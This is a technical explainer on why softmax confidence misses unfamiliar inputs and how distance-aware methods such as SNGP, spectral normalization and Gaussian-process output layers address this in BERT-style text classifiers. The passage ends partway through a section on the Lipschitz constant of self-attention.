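# Distance-aware uncertainty and embedding-based novelty detection in pretrained transformers and language models

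## Why does a language model's confidence fail to show that an input is unfamiliar?

Some machine-learning models have distance-aware uncertainty, which means that their predictions become less certain as inputs get farther from the training data. Embedding-based novelty detection has the same purpose but leaves the model unchanged, measuring how far its internal representation of a new input is from its representations of the training data. Both address a common fault of neural networks, which often give confident predictions for inputs unlike anything in their training data. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that they come from a different source than the training data, and call inputs from the same source in-distribution. A system that could tell the two apart could lower its confidence on OOD inputs, decline to answer, or pass the case to a person.

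Suppose a bank's chatbot can check a balance, transfer money or report a lost card. A classifier assigns each message one of three labels, and the software starts the matching service. A customer types "Will it rain in Leeds tomorrow?" No label is right, but the classifier has to divide all its probability among the three, and it may well put 97% on one. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a weather chatbot. Users can write about anything, so the system must decide in real time whether to abstain or call a service it has. Small classifiers still do much of this work alongside large language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) lists spam filtering, choosing a tool for an AI agent and rating support tickets among their uses.

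### From a message to a probability

Much of the research on text classifiers uses BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018). BERT is a transformer, a neural network whose layers combine information from all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text. In pretraining, it is trained on unlabelled text, some 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, to fill in hidden tokens and predict whether one passage followed another in the original. Fine-tuning then adjusts all of its parameters using labelled examples of a single task, such as bank messages labelled with the correct service.

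The last layer of BERT produces a vector, called an embedding, for every token. In the smaller of the two original versions, each embedding has 768 numbers. BERT places a special classification token in front of every input and uses that token's final vector as the embedding of the whole message. The published code then sends this vector through the pooler, a small extra layer that mixes the numbers and squeezes each of them into the range from −1 to 1. Devlin and colleagues warn that without fine-tuning, the classification token's vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence, because pretraining shaped it only for the task of matching passages. Researchers can measure distances using the classification token's vector, the pooler's output or an average over all tokens, and the result can depend on which they choose.

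The classifier itself is one more layer. It holds a weight vector w for each label and multiplies it with the embedding z to give that label's score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

p(label k) = exp(w_k · z) / Σ_j exp(w_j · z)

The largest of these values, the maximum softmax probability, is the usual baseline measure of confidence.

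### What softmax confidence measures

With two labels, the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + e^−g), where g is the gap between the two logits. A gap of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a gap of 0 gives 0.5. The embeddings with a gap of 0 form the decision boundary. Since g equals (w₁ − w₂) · z, it is proportional to the embedding's signed perpendicular distance from that boundary, and the probability depends on nothing else about the embedding.

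Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates, the gap equals the first coordinate, and the training messages for the two services cluster tightly around (2, 0) and (−2, 0).

| Embedding | Position | Logit gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | Inside a training cluster | 2 | 0.88 |
| (20, 0) | Same direction, ten times as long | 20 | 0.999999998 |
| (2, 1000) | Very far away, parallel to the boundary | 2 | 0.88 |
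| (0, 0) | Midway between the clusters | 0 | 0.50 |

The classifier is nearly certain about the second embedding, although it resembles no training message. The third is a thousand units from any data and gets the same confidence as a typical customer request. The classifier is least confident about the fourth, which is much closer to the data than the second or third. Liu and colleagues explain that an ordinary classifier computes confidence from distance to the decision boundaries, not from distance to the training data.

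Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, write each logit as the product of the weight vector's length, the embedding's length and the cosine of the angle between them. The embedding's length therefore multiplies every logit, so a longer embedding in the same direction always sharpens the prediction.

Softmax also discards information that the logits still hold. Logits of 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12 and 10, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the energy score, the negative logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, which retains their overall level. The energy score still cannot distinguish (2, 1000) from an ordinary message if the weight vectors ignore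 the second coordinate, because the two inputs then have identical logits.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, can become almost fully confident on inputs far from their training data. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and acts as a linear function plus a constant within each. If an input is multiplied by ever larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. The gaps between logits then grow linearly with the multiplier, and under a mild condition on the weights, the confidence tends to 1 for almost every starting input. Dividing all logits by a constant does not prevent this. The paper also proves that radial basis function networks,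 whose outputs fade with distance from stored training examples, tend instead to equal probabilities for all labels, so overconfidence far from the data comes from the network's design rather than from classification itself.

The theorem, however, assumes that inputs can be scaled up without limit, and text messages cannot be. BERT's attention layers are not piecewise linear either, and the pooler's squeezing keeps the length of its 768-number output below about 28. Pearce and colleagues therefore regard the picture of runaway confidence as misleading. In favour of softmax, they argue that a deep network filters its input for the features that separate the training labels. An unrelated input usually has few of those features, or has them in odd combinations, so its embedding tends to be short and to point away from every weight vector. Both tendencies usually lower the confidence, so the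 question about rain may get a low score after all. But this effect is a by-product of training for a different purpose and is not guaranteed. It should be weakest for unrelated requests that share the bank's vocabulary.

### Distance awareness and feature collapse

What would a guarantee look like? Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, define a model as distance aware if some summary u of its predictive distribution, such as its entropy or variance, satisfies

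u(x) = v(d(x, training data))

where v is a monotonic function (here, one that rises with distance) and d is the average distance between the input x and the training examples. The distance has to be one of meaning. "Freeze my card" and "freeze my cake" differ by two letters but lie far apart, while "freeze my card" and "I need the plastic blocked" should lie close together.

Liu and colleagues justify the definition with a worst-case argument. Training data give a model no information about the correct labels outside its domain, so they assume those labels are as unfavourable as possible. For a broad family of scoring rules, the best prediction is then a mixture of the model's learned prediction, weighted by the probability that the input belongs to the domain, and equal probabilities for all labels, weighted by the probability that it does not. For the question about rain, each of the three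 services should get a probability of about a third. To form the mixture, a model needs to estimate whether the input belongs to the domain, and distance from the training data is the natural basis for that estimate. The worst-case assumption is harsh, as they acknowledge. If the bank's data cover lost cards but not stolen ones, a message about a stolen card is new, but the lost-card service is still a much better guess than the other two.

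The averaging in the definition is also questionable. Liu and colleagues used the squared distance in their 2020 version, and for ordinary straight-line distance, the average squared distance to the data equals the squared distance to the data's centre plus a constant. Applied to the embeddings in the table above, this would make the midpoint (0, 0) the most familiar place, even though no data lies there. Practical methods don't follow the definition exactly. SNGP, which rebuilds the network's output layer, gives most weight to nearby training examples, and the Mahalanobis score, which works on an unmodified model, measures the distance to the nearest class.

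Softmax and distance scores are both computed from embeddings, and an embedding may already have lost the difference that makes an input unfamiliar. Feature collapse is the mapping of clearly different inputs to nearly the same embedding. For example, a bank's classifier that only has to separate transfers from balances and lost cards can recognize a transfer by detecting that the customer wants something moved. It need not distinguish "move my savings to my other account" from "move my prescription to another pharmacy". If both messages have the same embedding, no score computed from it can separate them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, consider this a basic defect of the whole approach, because a classifier of cats and dogs need not learn what distinguishes an airplane from both. The objection is strongest for a model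 that learned only its task. A pretrained language model begins fine-tuning with many more distinctions than the bank's task requires, but how many of them survive is an open question.

### Unfamiliar, ambiguous or wrong

Discussions of uncertainty often conflate three questions about an input: whether it is unfamiliar, whether it is ambiguous, and whether the model's answer to it is wrong. These problems can occur separately in the chatbot. "My card and my money are gone" is familiar but ambiguous, since it could call for the lost-card service or a balance check, and two employees might label it differently. "I can't find my card payment from Friday" has one right label, the balance service, but a classifier that reacts to "can't find my card" will confidently choose another. "Me card's been nicked, mate" may look like nothing in the training data and still be sent to the right service.

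The standard vocabulary covers the first two questions. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) define aleatoric uncertainty as uncertainty from noise in the process behind the data, which more examples will not remove, and epistemic uncertainty as ignorance about the right model, which more examples can reduce. The ambiguous message is a case of aleatoric uncertainty, and the question about rain is a case of epistemic uncertainty. They add that the division is a modelling convention, not a fact about the data. For example, the ambiguous message might become clear if the classifier could also see the customer's recent transactions.

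Epistemic uncertainty is also not quite the same as unfamiliarity. Li and colleagues point out that unlimited in-distribution data would reduce a model's uncertainty about its own parameters to zero, but OOD inputs would still exist. For example, a bank will still get questions about the weather no matter how many banking messages it collects.

A softmax score mixes these questions. It should be low for the ambiguous message, where the correct prediction is split between two services, and it may be high for the unfamiliar one. A pure distance score instead flags the slang message, which the model answers correctly, and passes the Friday payment, which it answers incorrectly. This matters for selective prediction, where a model answers only when uncertainty is below a threshold, because the aim is to avoid wrong answers and novelty is at best a sign of them.

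### Kinds of shift and how to score a detector

Inputs can be unfamiliar through domain shift or semantic shift. In domain shift, the kind of text changes, as when a bank trains a classifier on typed chat and then gives it transcripts of phone calls. The old labels often still apply, so a good classifier should usually answer. In semantic shift, the kind of text stays the same but the meaning or class is new, as when a customer in the same chat window asks for a mortgage that the bot cannot arrange. No label is correct, so the bot should abstain. Researchers also call out-of-distribution (OOD) data near or far depending on how closely it resembles the training data. The mortgage request is near, and a question about rain is farther away. Near cases are generally harder to detect because they share words, style and topic with the training data.

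Papers repeatedly use four measures. The first three evaluate a novelty score on a mix of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, and the fourth evaluates stated confidence.

| Measure | What it measures | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | The probability that a random OOD input scores as more novel than a random in-distribution one | 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect |
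| AUPR (area under the precision-recall curve) | How well the flagged inputs are truly OOD (precision) as the detector catches more of the OOD inputs (recall) | Higher is better; chance equals the OOD share of the test set |
| False positive rate at 95% | The share of OOD inputs that pass as familiar when the threshold admits 95% of in-distribution inputs | Lower is better; 0.6 means that 60 in 100 foreign requests get through |
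| Expected calibration error (ECE) | The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy | 0 is perfect; 0.05 is an average miss of five percentage points |

AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a working chatbot has to use a single threshold, which is why the false positive rate is also reported. AUPR and the false positive rate depend on which group a paper counts as positive. Some papers count in-distribution inputs as positive, so their figures are not comparable with those that follow the table's definition.

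ECE needs the most careful interpretation. In practice, researchers group predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the result depends on the choice of bins. A program can also have a low ECE without distinguishing between inputs. If 60% of the bank's messages concern balances, a program that answers "balance" with confidence 0.6 every time has an ECE of zero on those messages. Its AUROC for novelty is 0.5, because it gives the question about rain the same score as everything else.

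Temperature scaling, the common remedy for poor calibration, divides all logits by a constant chosen on held-out data. It can make confidence match accuracy on banking messages, but as Gillis and Trappenberg stress, a calibrated model can remain confidently wrong once the inputs change. In the two-label case, for example, a constant of 2 lowers confidence from 0.88 to 0.73 for the ordinary message at (2, 0) and from 0.999999998 to 0.99995 for the unfamiliar one at (20, 0). Every confidence moves toward one half but their order stays the same, so the AUROC does not change.

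## How do spectral normalization and a Gaussian-process output layer measure distance from the training data?

Liu and colleagues introduced the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) in 2020 and extended it in 2022. SNGP uses spectral normalization to limit the weights of an ordinary classifier's hidden layers, so that clearly different inputs keep different embeddings. It also replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty depends on distance from its data. Unlike temperature scaling, SNGP adjusts confidence separately for each input, shrinking the logits more the farther the input's embedding lies from the training embeddings.

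### The worst-case argument

The worst-case argument for distance awareness treats prediction as a game. A model assigns a probability to each label, and an imagined opponent called nature then picks the true label. Nature has to follow the pattern in the data on inputs from the training domain, but everywhere else it may pick whatever gives the model the largest penalty. The penalty is a strictly proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the true label, meets this definition, but ECE does not, because a model can reach zero ECE while ignoring its input.

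Suppose the bank's classifier gives its three services probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 for the question about rain. In the worst case, the true label is the service given 0.01, and the loss is −ln 0.01, or 4.6. If the classifier had given each service a third, the loss would be ln 3, or 1.1, whatever the label. Equal probabilities have the lowest worst-case loss because any unequal set includes a probability below a third, and the true label could be the service given that probability. The same holds for the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the outcome, where the worst-case loss is 1.92 for the unequal prediction and 0.67 for the equal one. Liu and colleagues prove the result for all Bregman scores, a family of rules that includes both. For these rules, the prediction with the greatest entropy has the lowest worst-case loss, and if the probabilities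 only have to sum to one, entropy is greatest when they are equal.

To cover all inputs at once, the proof splits the expected loss into a part from inside the domain and a part from outside it. Nature cannot change the inside part, and equal probabilities minimize the outside part at every point. With K labels, the mixture described earlier is therefore optimal:

p(label | x) = p_learned(label | x) · P(x inside) + (1/K) · P(x outside)

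If the rain question has a one-in-ten chance of belonging to the domain, the probability of the classifier's top-ranked service falls from 0.97 to about 0.40 (0.097 + 0.3).

In the 2022 version, Liu and colleagues concede that equal probabilities are a conservative choice, which assumes that nature is adversarial and that the labels are distinct in meaning. These assumptions are reasonable for a cancer prognosis model, where the wrong cancer type may call for an entirely different treatment, but not for an image classifier trained on trucks and shown a pickup truck, where "truck" is plainly a better guess than "frog". The bank's stolen-card message is similar to the pickup truck, so the argument for equal probabilities is weakest for inputs close to the training data, where a detector is most needed.

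The proof also assumes that the domain probability is known, which it never is. Liu and colleagues say they do not offer the formula as a practical algorithm. They use it to show that a good prediction has to use the domain probability, because the optimal formula contains it. They also call distance awareness a necessary condition, which is a stronger claim than the proof supports, because a separate classifier trained to recognize unrelated text could also estimate the domain probability. Distance does have the advantage of needing no examples of unfamiliar inputs.

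The proof also has a smaller gap, because it assumes that every input lies wholly inside or wholly outside the domain. Under that assumption, the formula only switches between the learned prediction and equal probabilities. When it is uncertain whether an input belongs to the domain, the formula's mixture of the two is sensible but not quite optimal. Suppose a message has an even chance of belonging to the domain, where its label would certainly be "balance". The formula gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, with a worst-case expected log loss of 1.10. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 do slightly better, at 1.04, because the worst-case label for a message outside the domain is never "balance".

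### Keeping distances through the hidden layers

Distances in the output layer mean something only if the hidden layers have preserved the differences among inputs. Liu and colleagues express this as a bi-Lipschitz condition on the mapping h from inputs to embeddings:

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

Here L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound rules out feature collapse, so "move my savings" and "move my prescription" cannot share an embedding if they differ as inputs. The upper bound prevents a trivial change, such as a typo, from moving the embedding far.

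Many modern networks, transformers among them, consist of residual blocks. Such a block computes some function g of its input and adds the result to the input, so its output is x + g(x). Suppose g is α-Lipschitz with α below 1, meaning that g never makes the distance between two inputs more than α times as large. Take two inputs x and x′ at distance d. After the block, the difference between them is

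(x − x′) + (g(x) − g(x′))

The first bracket has length d and the second has length at most αd. Their sum has length at most (1 + α)d, when they point in the same direction, and at least (1 − α)d, when they point in opposite directions. One block therefore multiplies every distance by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α, and a stack of n blocks multiplies it by a factor between (1 − α)ⁿ and (1 + α)ⁿ.

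With three blocks and α = 0.5, the lower factor is 0.5³ = 0.125 and the upper factor is 1.5³ = 3.375, so two inputs that start one unit apart end between 0.125 and 3.375 units apart. They cannot merge because the skip connection in each block adds back a copy of x, which always carries some of the difference through.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With α = 0.5, twelve blocks can shrink distances to 0.0002 of their original size or grow them 130-fold. With α = 0.95, the lower bound after twelve blocks is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the original distance, which guarantees little more than that distinct inputs stay distinct. At α = 1 even that isn't guaranteed, because g(x) = −x meets the bound and makes the block map every input to zero. The formal statement in both papers allows α = 1, but the proof requires α < 1.

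The theorem also requires the input and the embedding to have the same number of dimensions, but most networks compress their inputs and so must lose some information. Liu and colleagues accept that strictly preserving distances is impossible in practice and probably undesirable, because a very tight bound pushes each block toward copying its input, and a network whose blocks only copy their inputs learns nothing. They therefore aim to preserve distances approximately.

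The theorem covers distances between the numbers that enter the network, which can differ from distances in meaning. Adding "not" to a sentence, for example, changes one token but may reverse the meaning. Liu and colleagues reply that a bound on input distance still implies a looser bound on distance in meaning, with constants that depend on how much the two distances differ at each point. If "not" moves a sentence one unit in input distance but ten units in meaning, the lower factor of 0.125 becomes 0.0125 relative to meaning. The looser bound is correct, but it guarantees very little for the changes that matter most. The network must therefore learn distances that better reflect meaning during training. Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* that a network has both the freedom and an incentive to learn features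 whose distances are more meaningful than those of its raw inputs.

### Limiting a weight matrix

Making g Lipschitz means limiting how much it can stretch distances. In the simplest case, g multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant vector and applies an activation function. Adding the constant vector does not change distances, and common activation functions such as ReLU do not increase them. So g stretches distances by at most the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. This factor is the largest singular value of W, also called its spectral norm.

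Power iteration estimates only the largest singular value, since computing all the singular values of a large matrix at every training step would be slow. It takes a random vector, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length one, and repeats. Each round multiplies the vector's component along W's direction of greatest stretch by more than its other components, so the vector turns toward that direction. For example, suppose W triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. A starting vector that points equally along both coordinates gives an estimate of 2.24. After one round, the vector points nine times as far along the first coordinate as along the second, and the estimate is 2.98, close to the true value of 3. Liu and colleagues found one round per training step sufficient. Standard implementations reuse the vector from the previous step,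 and the estimate stays accurate because the weights change only slightly between steps.

If the estimate λ exceeds a chosen bound c, spectral normalization replaces W with (c/λ)W; otherwise, it leaves W unchanged. With λ = 3 and c = 0.95, it multiplies every weight by 0.317. This reduces the greatest stretch from 3 to 0.95, but it also reduces the stretch along the second coordinate from 1 to 0.317. A low bound can reduce accuracy because the method scales down the stretch in every direction, not only the greatest one.

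Liu and colleagues recommend the smallest bound that keeps the accuracy of the original network, and suggest trying 0.9, 0.95, 1, 2 and upward. Values between 0.95 and 1 work for fully connected layers, such as those in a transformer. Convolutional layers, common in image networks, need much larger bounds. The bound was 6 for the main image classifiers and 10 for a network that reads bacterial DNA. The theorem gives no useful lower bound at these values, because 1 − 6 is negative. The networks may still preserve distance, since a bound below 1 is sufficient for that but not necessary. The 2020 paper leaves open whether the rule controls convolutions too loosely or some other mechanism is at work. Batch normalization and dropout complicate matters further because they also rescale what a layer does.

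### A Gaussian process as the last layer

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before any data arrive, the function's value at each embedding is a normally distributed unknown with mean 0 and variance 1. A kernel states how strongly the values at two embeddings h and h′ are correlated, and SNGP uses the radial basis function kernel:

k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2)

The correlation between the function's values at two embeddings is 1 when the embeddings are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. Learning the value at one embedding therefore gives a lot of information about the values at nearby embeddings and almost none about those far away.

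With a single training point and a noise-free observation of 2, the exact Gaussian process has a simple solution. For a new embedding at distance d from the training point, the expected value is 2k and the remaining variance is 1 − k², or 1 − exp(−d²), where k = exp(−d²/2) is the kernel value between the two embeddings.

| Distance d | Kernel k | Variance | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
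| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.27 |

As an embedding moves away from the training data, the variance rises toward its maximum of 1 and the expected value returns to 0. If the value is a logit, both changes lower the classifier's confidence. The variance is already 0.9999 at d = 3, so the layer separates near inputs from far ones but hardly ranks the far ones. The length scale, which is the unit of distance, determines where this happens. SNGP's default is 2.0, and Liu and colleagues report that performance depends little on the length scale, probably because the hidden layers adapt their embeddings to the kernel during training.

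With N training examples, the exact calculation has to invert an N × N matrix, and doubling the data makes this eight times as much work. SNGP avoids the inversion by means of random Fourier features. It turns each embedding h into D numbers of the form

φ_j(h) = √(2/D) · cos(w_j · h + b_j)

The entries of w_j come from a standard normal distribution and b_j is a random angle between 0 and 2π. Training never changes either. To see why this works, multiply one feature of h by the same feature of h′ and apply the rule for a product of cosines. Apart from the factor 1/D, the result is

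cos(w · (h − h′)) + cos(w · (h + h′) + 2b)

The second term averages to zero over random angles b. The first averages to exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2) over normally distributed w, which is the kernel k(h, h′). The dot product φ(h) · φ(h′) is therefore a random estimate of k(h, h′) that improves as D grows. With 1,024 features, the estimate is typically off by about 0.03 for two distant embeddings, whose true kernel value is near zero. When Liu and colleagues fitted a curve to two clusters of points on a line, the random-feature layer followed the exact Gaussian process, but the approximation added small periodic ripples.

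Each label now has a weight vector β, and its logit is φ(h) · β. This is an ordinary linear layer applied to φ(h), so gradient descent can train it together with the hidden layers, using the usual classification loss plus a penalty on the size of β. Training yields a single best β, but computing a variance requires a distribution over β, which has no exact formula for classification.

SNGP fills the gap with a Laplace approximation, which replaces the true distribution with a normal one centred on the best β and matches its width to the curvature of the loss there. Where the loss curves sharply, the data fix β tightly. For one label, with training example i receiving predicted probability p_i, the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ, called the precision matrix, is

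Σ⁻¹ = I + Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) φ_i φ_iᵀ

The identity matrix I represents the initial belief about β, and the sum runs over the training examples. Each example adds precision along its own feature vector φ_i. A new input then has the predictive variance

var(x) = φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x)

which is small if its features resemble those of many training examples and large if they resemble none.

The factor p(1 − p) makes an example's contribution depend on the model's confidence in it. An example at p = 0.5 adds 0.25, one at p = 0.9 adds 0.09, and one at p = 0.99 adds only about 0.01. If all training examples sit at the same embedding and their contributions total s, the variance at distance d works out to

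1 − (s / (1 + s)) · exp(−d²)

As s grows, this approaches the exact noise-free answer in the table. A hundred examples at p = 0.9 give s = 9, and the variance is 0.10 at the training point, 0.30 at d = 0.5 and 0.98 at d = 2. With only one such example, the variance at the training point is 0.92. The variance therefore depends on distance, how many examples lie nearby and how confidently the model has fitted them.

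Because the precision matrix is a sum over examples, SNGP can build it batch by batch during the last pass through the training data and invert it once at the end. In principle, the hidden layers should stay fixed during that pass, but Liu and colleagues saw no significant difference when they let training continue. For very large datasets, they instead use a moving average that keeps 99.9% of the old matrix at each step and adds a small contribution from the new batch. When there are many labels, they use one shared matrix instead of a separate one for each label.

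| Setting | What it controls | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm bound c | Greatest stretch of a weight matrix | Tuned; 0.95 for BERT's pooler, 6 for Wide ResNet image classifiers |
| Power iterations | Accuracy of the spectral norm estimate | 1 per training step |
| Random features D | Accuracy of the kernel estimate | 1,024, or 2,048 with BERT |
| Length scale | Unit of distance in the kernel | 2.0 |
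| Kernel amplitude | Overall size of the variance | Tuned; from 0.001 for DNA to 20 for CIFAR-10 images |
| Ridge factor | Starting precision, which keeps the matrix invertible | 0.001, with the moving average |
| Discount factor | Share of the old matrix kept at each step | 0.999, with the moving average |

According to Liu and colleagues, a new task requires tuning only the norm bound and the kernel amplitude.

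The layer captures only part of the model's uncertainty. Fortuin and colleagues note that the Laplace approximation describes a single peak, so it misses other, equally good solutions for β. SNGP also leaves out uncertainty about the hidden layers' weights, so the variance does not reflect how different the embeddings might have been if training had started from a different random initialization. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, capture some of that uncertainty, and both groups also build ensembles of their distance-aware models.

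### From variance to a class probability

For each input, the layer produces a normal distribution over each logit, but the chatbot needs probabilities. The correct probability is the average of the softmax output over that distribution. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025) stress in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* that this average has no closed form. The 2020 version of SNGP estimates it by drawing ten sets of logits, applying softmax to each and averaging the results. The network runs only once because all ten sets use the same embedding.

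The 2022 version uses a mean-field approximation instead:

p = softmax(logits / √(1 + λ · var(x))), with λ = π/8 ≈ 0.39

This resembles temperature scaling with a temperature that depends on the input. With two labels and a logit gap of 2, confidence is 0.88 at zero variance, 0.84 at a variance of 1, 0.71 at 10 and 0.58 at 100. A variance that cannot exceed 1 therefore lowers confidence only slightly by itself. If the expected value in the one-point example is a logit gap, confidence falls from 0.88 at the training point to 0.56 at d = 2. Nearly all of that drop comes from the logit gap shrinking toward zero, since confidence would fall to 0.57 even without the variance correction.

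The kernel amplitude multiplies the variance, so it can change that balance. A variance a hundred times as large would cut confidence at d = 0.5 from 0.84 to 0.64, even though such inputs are quite close to the training data. Liu and colleagues therefore choose the amplitude on held-out in-distribution examples, where underconfidence is penalized as much as overconfidence. Multiplying every variance by the same number keeps their order the same, and Liu and colleagues found that the amplitude had little effect on OOD detection.

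Sampling and the mean-field formula performed about equally well in their experiments. Mucsányi and colleagues are less satisfied with both methods. Sampling is noisy, and the computation needed for a given accuracy grows with the number of classes. Instead of softmax, they propose passing each logit through a function whose average over a normal distribution is easy to calculate, then dividing each result by their total. For the cumulative normal distribution Φ, the average is exactly Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²)), where μ and σ² are the logit's mean and variance. Only the final division is approximate. On synthetic logits, this method came closer to the true probabilities than earlier approximations. On image datasets, it gave SNGP and two related methods better uncertainty estimates than softmax sampling did.

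Far from the training data, all these approaches give the same prediction. Liu and colleagues prove that if the hidden layers preserve distance, the logits tend to zero and the probabilities tend to 1/K as an input moves away without limit. These probabilities match the prediction derived from the worst-case argument. However, the proof uses the true kernel, which random features only approximate.

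A system can flag unfamiliar inputs using the variance directly, or the Dempster-Shafer score, instead of the top probability. The Dempster-Shafer score is K / (K + the sum of the exponentials of the logits). For three services (K = 3), logits of 8, 0 and 0 give a score of 0.001, and logits of 0, 0 and 0 give 0.5. Like the energy score, it depends on the overall level of the logits, which in SNGP carries information about distance.

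### Why each half fails alone

The two moons dataset is a standard toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points on a plane, one for each class. Liu and colleagues drew 500 training points from each crescent and placed a third cluster elsewhere, which they left out of training. Their main network had twelve residual layers of 128 units. All the models separated the crescents almost perfectly, so any differences between them were in their uncertainty about the rest of the plane.

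An exact Gaussian process on the raw coordinates, the reference for such small problems, was confident near the crescents and uncertain everywhere else. An ensemble of ten ordinary networks was uncertain only along the boundary between the classes, and Monte Carlo dropout, which averages ten passes through one network with random units switched off, gave the same result. Both methods were confident about the unseen cluster, because averaging does not correct a confident mistake that all the models share.

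With a six-layer network, Liu and colleagues also tested each half of SNGP separately.

| Spectral normalization | Gaussian-process output | Result on the two moons |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Embeddings of familiar and unseen points lie close together; confidence is high far from the data |
| Yes | No | Embeddings keep the points apart, but confidence is still high far from the data |
| No | Yes | Confidence follows distance among the embeddings, but some unseen points have familiar embeddings |
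| Yes | Yes | Confidence is high near the crescents and low elsewhere |

Spectral normalization and a Gaussian-process output layer are both needed. Spectral normalization preserves distances, but an ordinary output layer does not use them. Such a layer assigns the earlier embedding (2, 1000) the same confidence as a typical message, whereas a Gaussian-process layer would compute a kernel value of zero and return equal probabilities. But a Gaussian-process layer cannot recover information that the hidden layers have discarded. If those layers give the prescription message the same embedding as a savings transfer, the message's variance will be as low as a real transfer's.

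The experiment illustrates the mechanism well, but under favourable conditions. Straight-line distance is meaningful on a plane, which is not true of text. The main network also expands the two coordinates to 128 and keeps that number, so it meets the theorem's condition on dimensions after the expansion. The evidence consists of coloured maps, without a numerical score. These maps also depend on the measure plotted. The main figure in the 2020 paper plots variance for the Gaussian-process models but top probability for the ensembles. When Liu and colleagues plotted probability for every model, the class boundary was more visible in the Gaussian-process maps too. They suggest that variance may be the better signal for detection.

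### Gradient penalties and variational Gaussian processes

Other methods combine the same two components differently. In 2020, van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which compares an embedding with a central point for each class and lowers its confidence as the distance to the nearest one grows. To prevent feature collapse, DUQ adds a penalty to the training loss instead of rescaling weights. This two-sided penalty pushes the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to small changes in the input, toward 1 from both above and below.

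Liu and colleagues object that this constraint suits residual networks badly. If x + g(x) must change at the same rate as x, the easiest solution is for g to become zero, so that the block only copies its input. Spectral normalization only limits how fast g can change. They also report that the constraint made training unstable and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. However, Liu and colleagues developed SNGP, a competing method, and in the 2022 comparison they replaced DUQ's output layer with their own because the original was hard to train with many classes. In the 2020 measurements on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network took 3.9 milliseconds per image, SNGP took 6.3, DUQ took 8.7 and an ensemble of ten took 38.

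A year later, van Amersfoort and colleagues kept spectral normalization and changed the Gaussian process. Their method, deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), is a form of deep kernel learning, in which a network supplies the embeddings that the kernel compares. DUE approximates the Gaussian process variationally, summarizing the training data with a small set of learned reference locations called inducing points. This avoids random features and their ripples, but predictions far from the data can then depend on where the inducing points lie. In the curve-fitting test, the exact Gaussian process returned to zero between the two clusters and beyond them, but a variational one did neither. Liu and colleagues do not claim on this evidence that their layer is better, and they acknowledge that newer variational methods may remove the problem. They object more strongly to the computation such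 models need, which they consider too great for tasks with as many classes as ImageNet's thousand.

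## Can a transformer satisfy the distance-preserving condition?

SNGP's guarantee covers a stack of residual blocks x + g(x) in which g shrinks every distance by at least some fixed factor. A transformer is also built from residual blocks, but it only partly matches this description. Each of the 12 layers in the smaller BERT model has an attention sublayer, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward sublayer, which processes each token separately. Each sublayer has its own skip connection, so the model has 24 residual blocks. Attention is the most serious difference from the stack that the guarantee covers.

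### Why dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant

An attention sublayer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens in the text. To find the weight that token i gives to token j, it multiplies the two vectors by learned query and key matrices, takes the dot product of the results, and applies softmax. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

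Their argument already works when each token is a single number. Take three tokens with the values 0, s and −s, and let the score between two tokens be a times their product, where a stands for the learned weights. The first token's scores are all zero, so it gives each token a weight of one third, and its output is the average, 0. Now raise the first token slightly, from 0 to t. Its score with the second token becomes positive and its score with the third becomes negative, so weight moves from −s to s and the output rises. For N tokens, the output changes at the rate

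a · (variance of the token values) + 1/N

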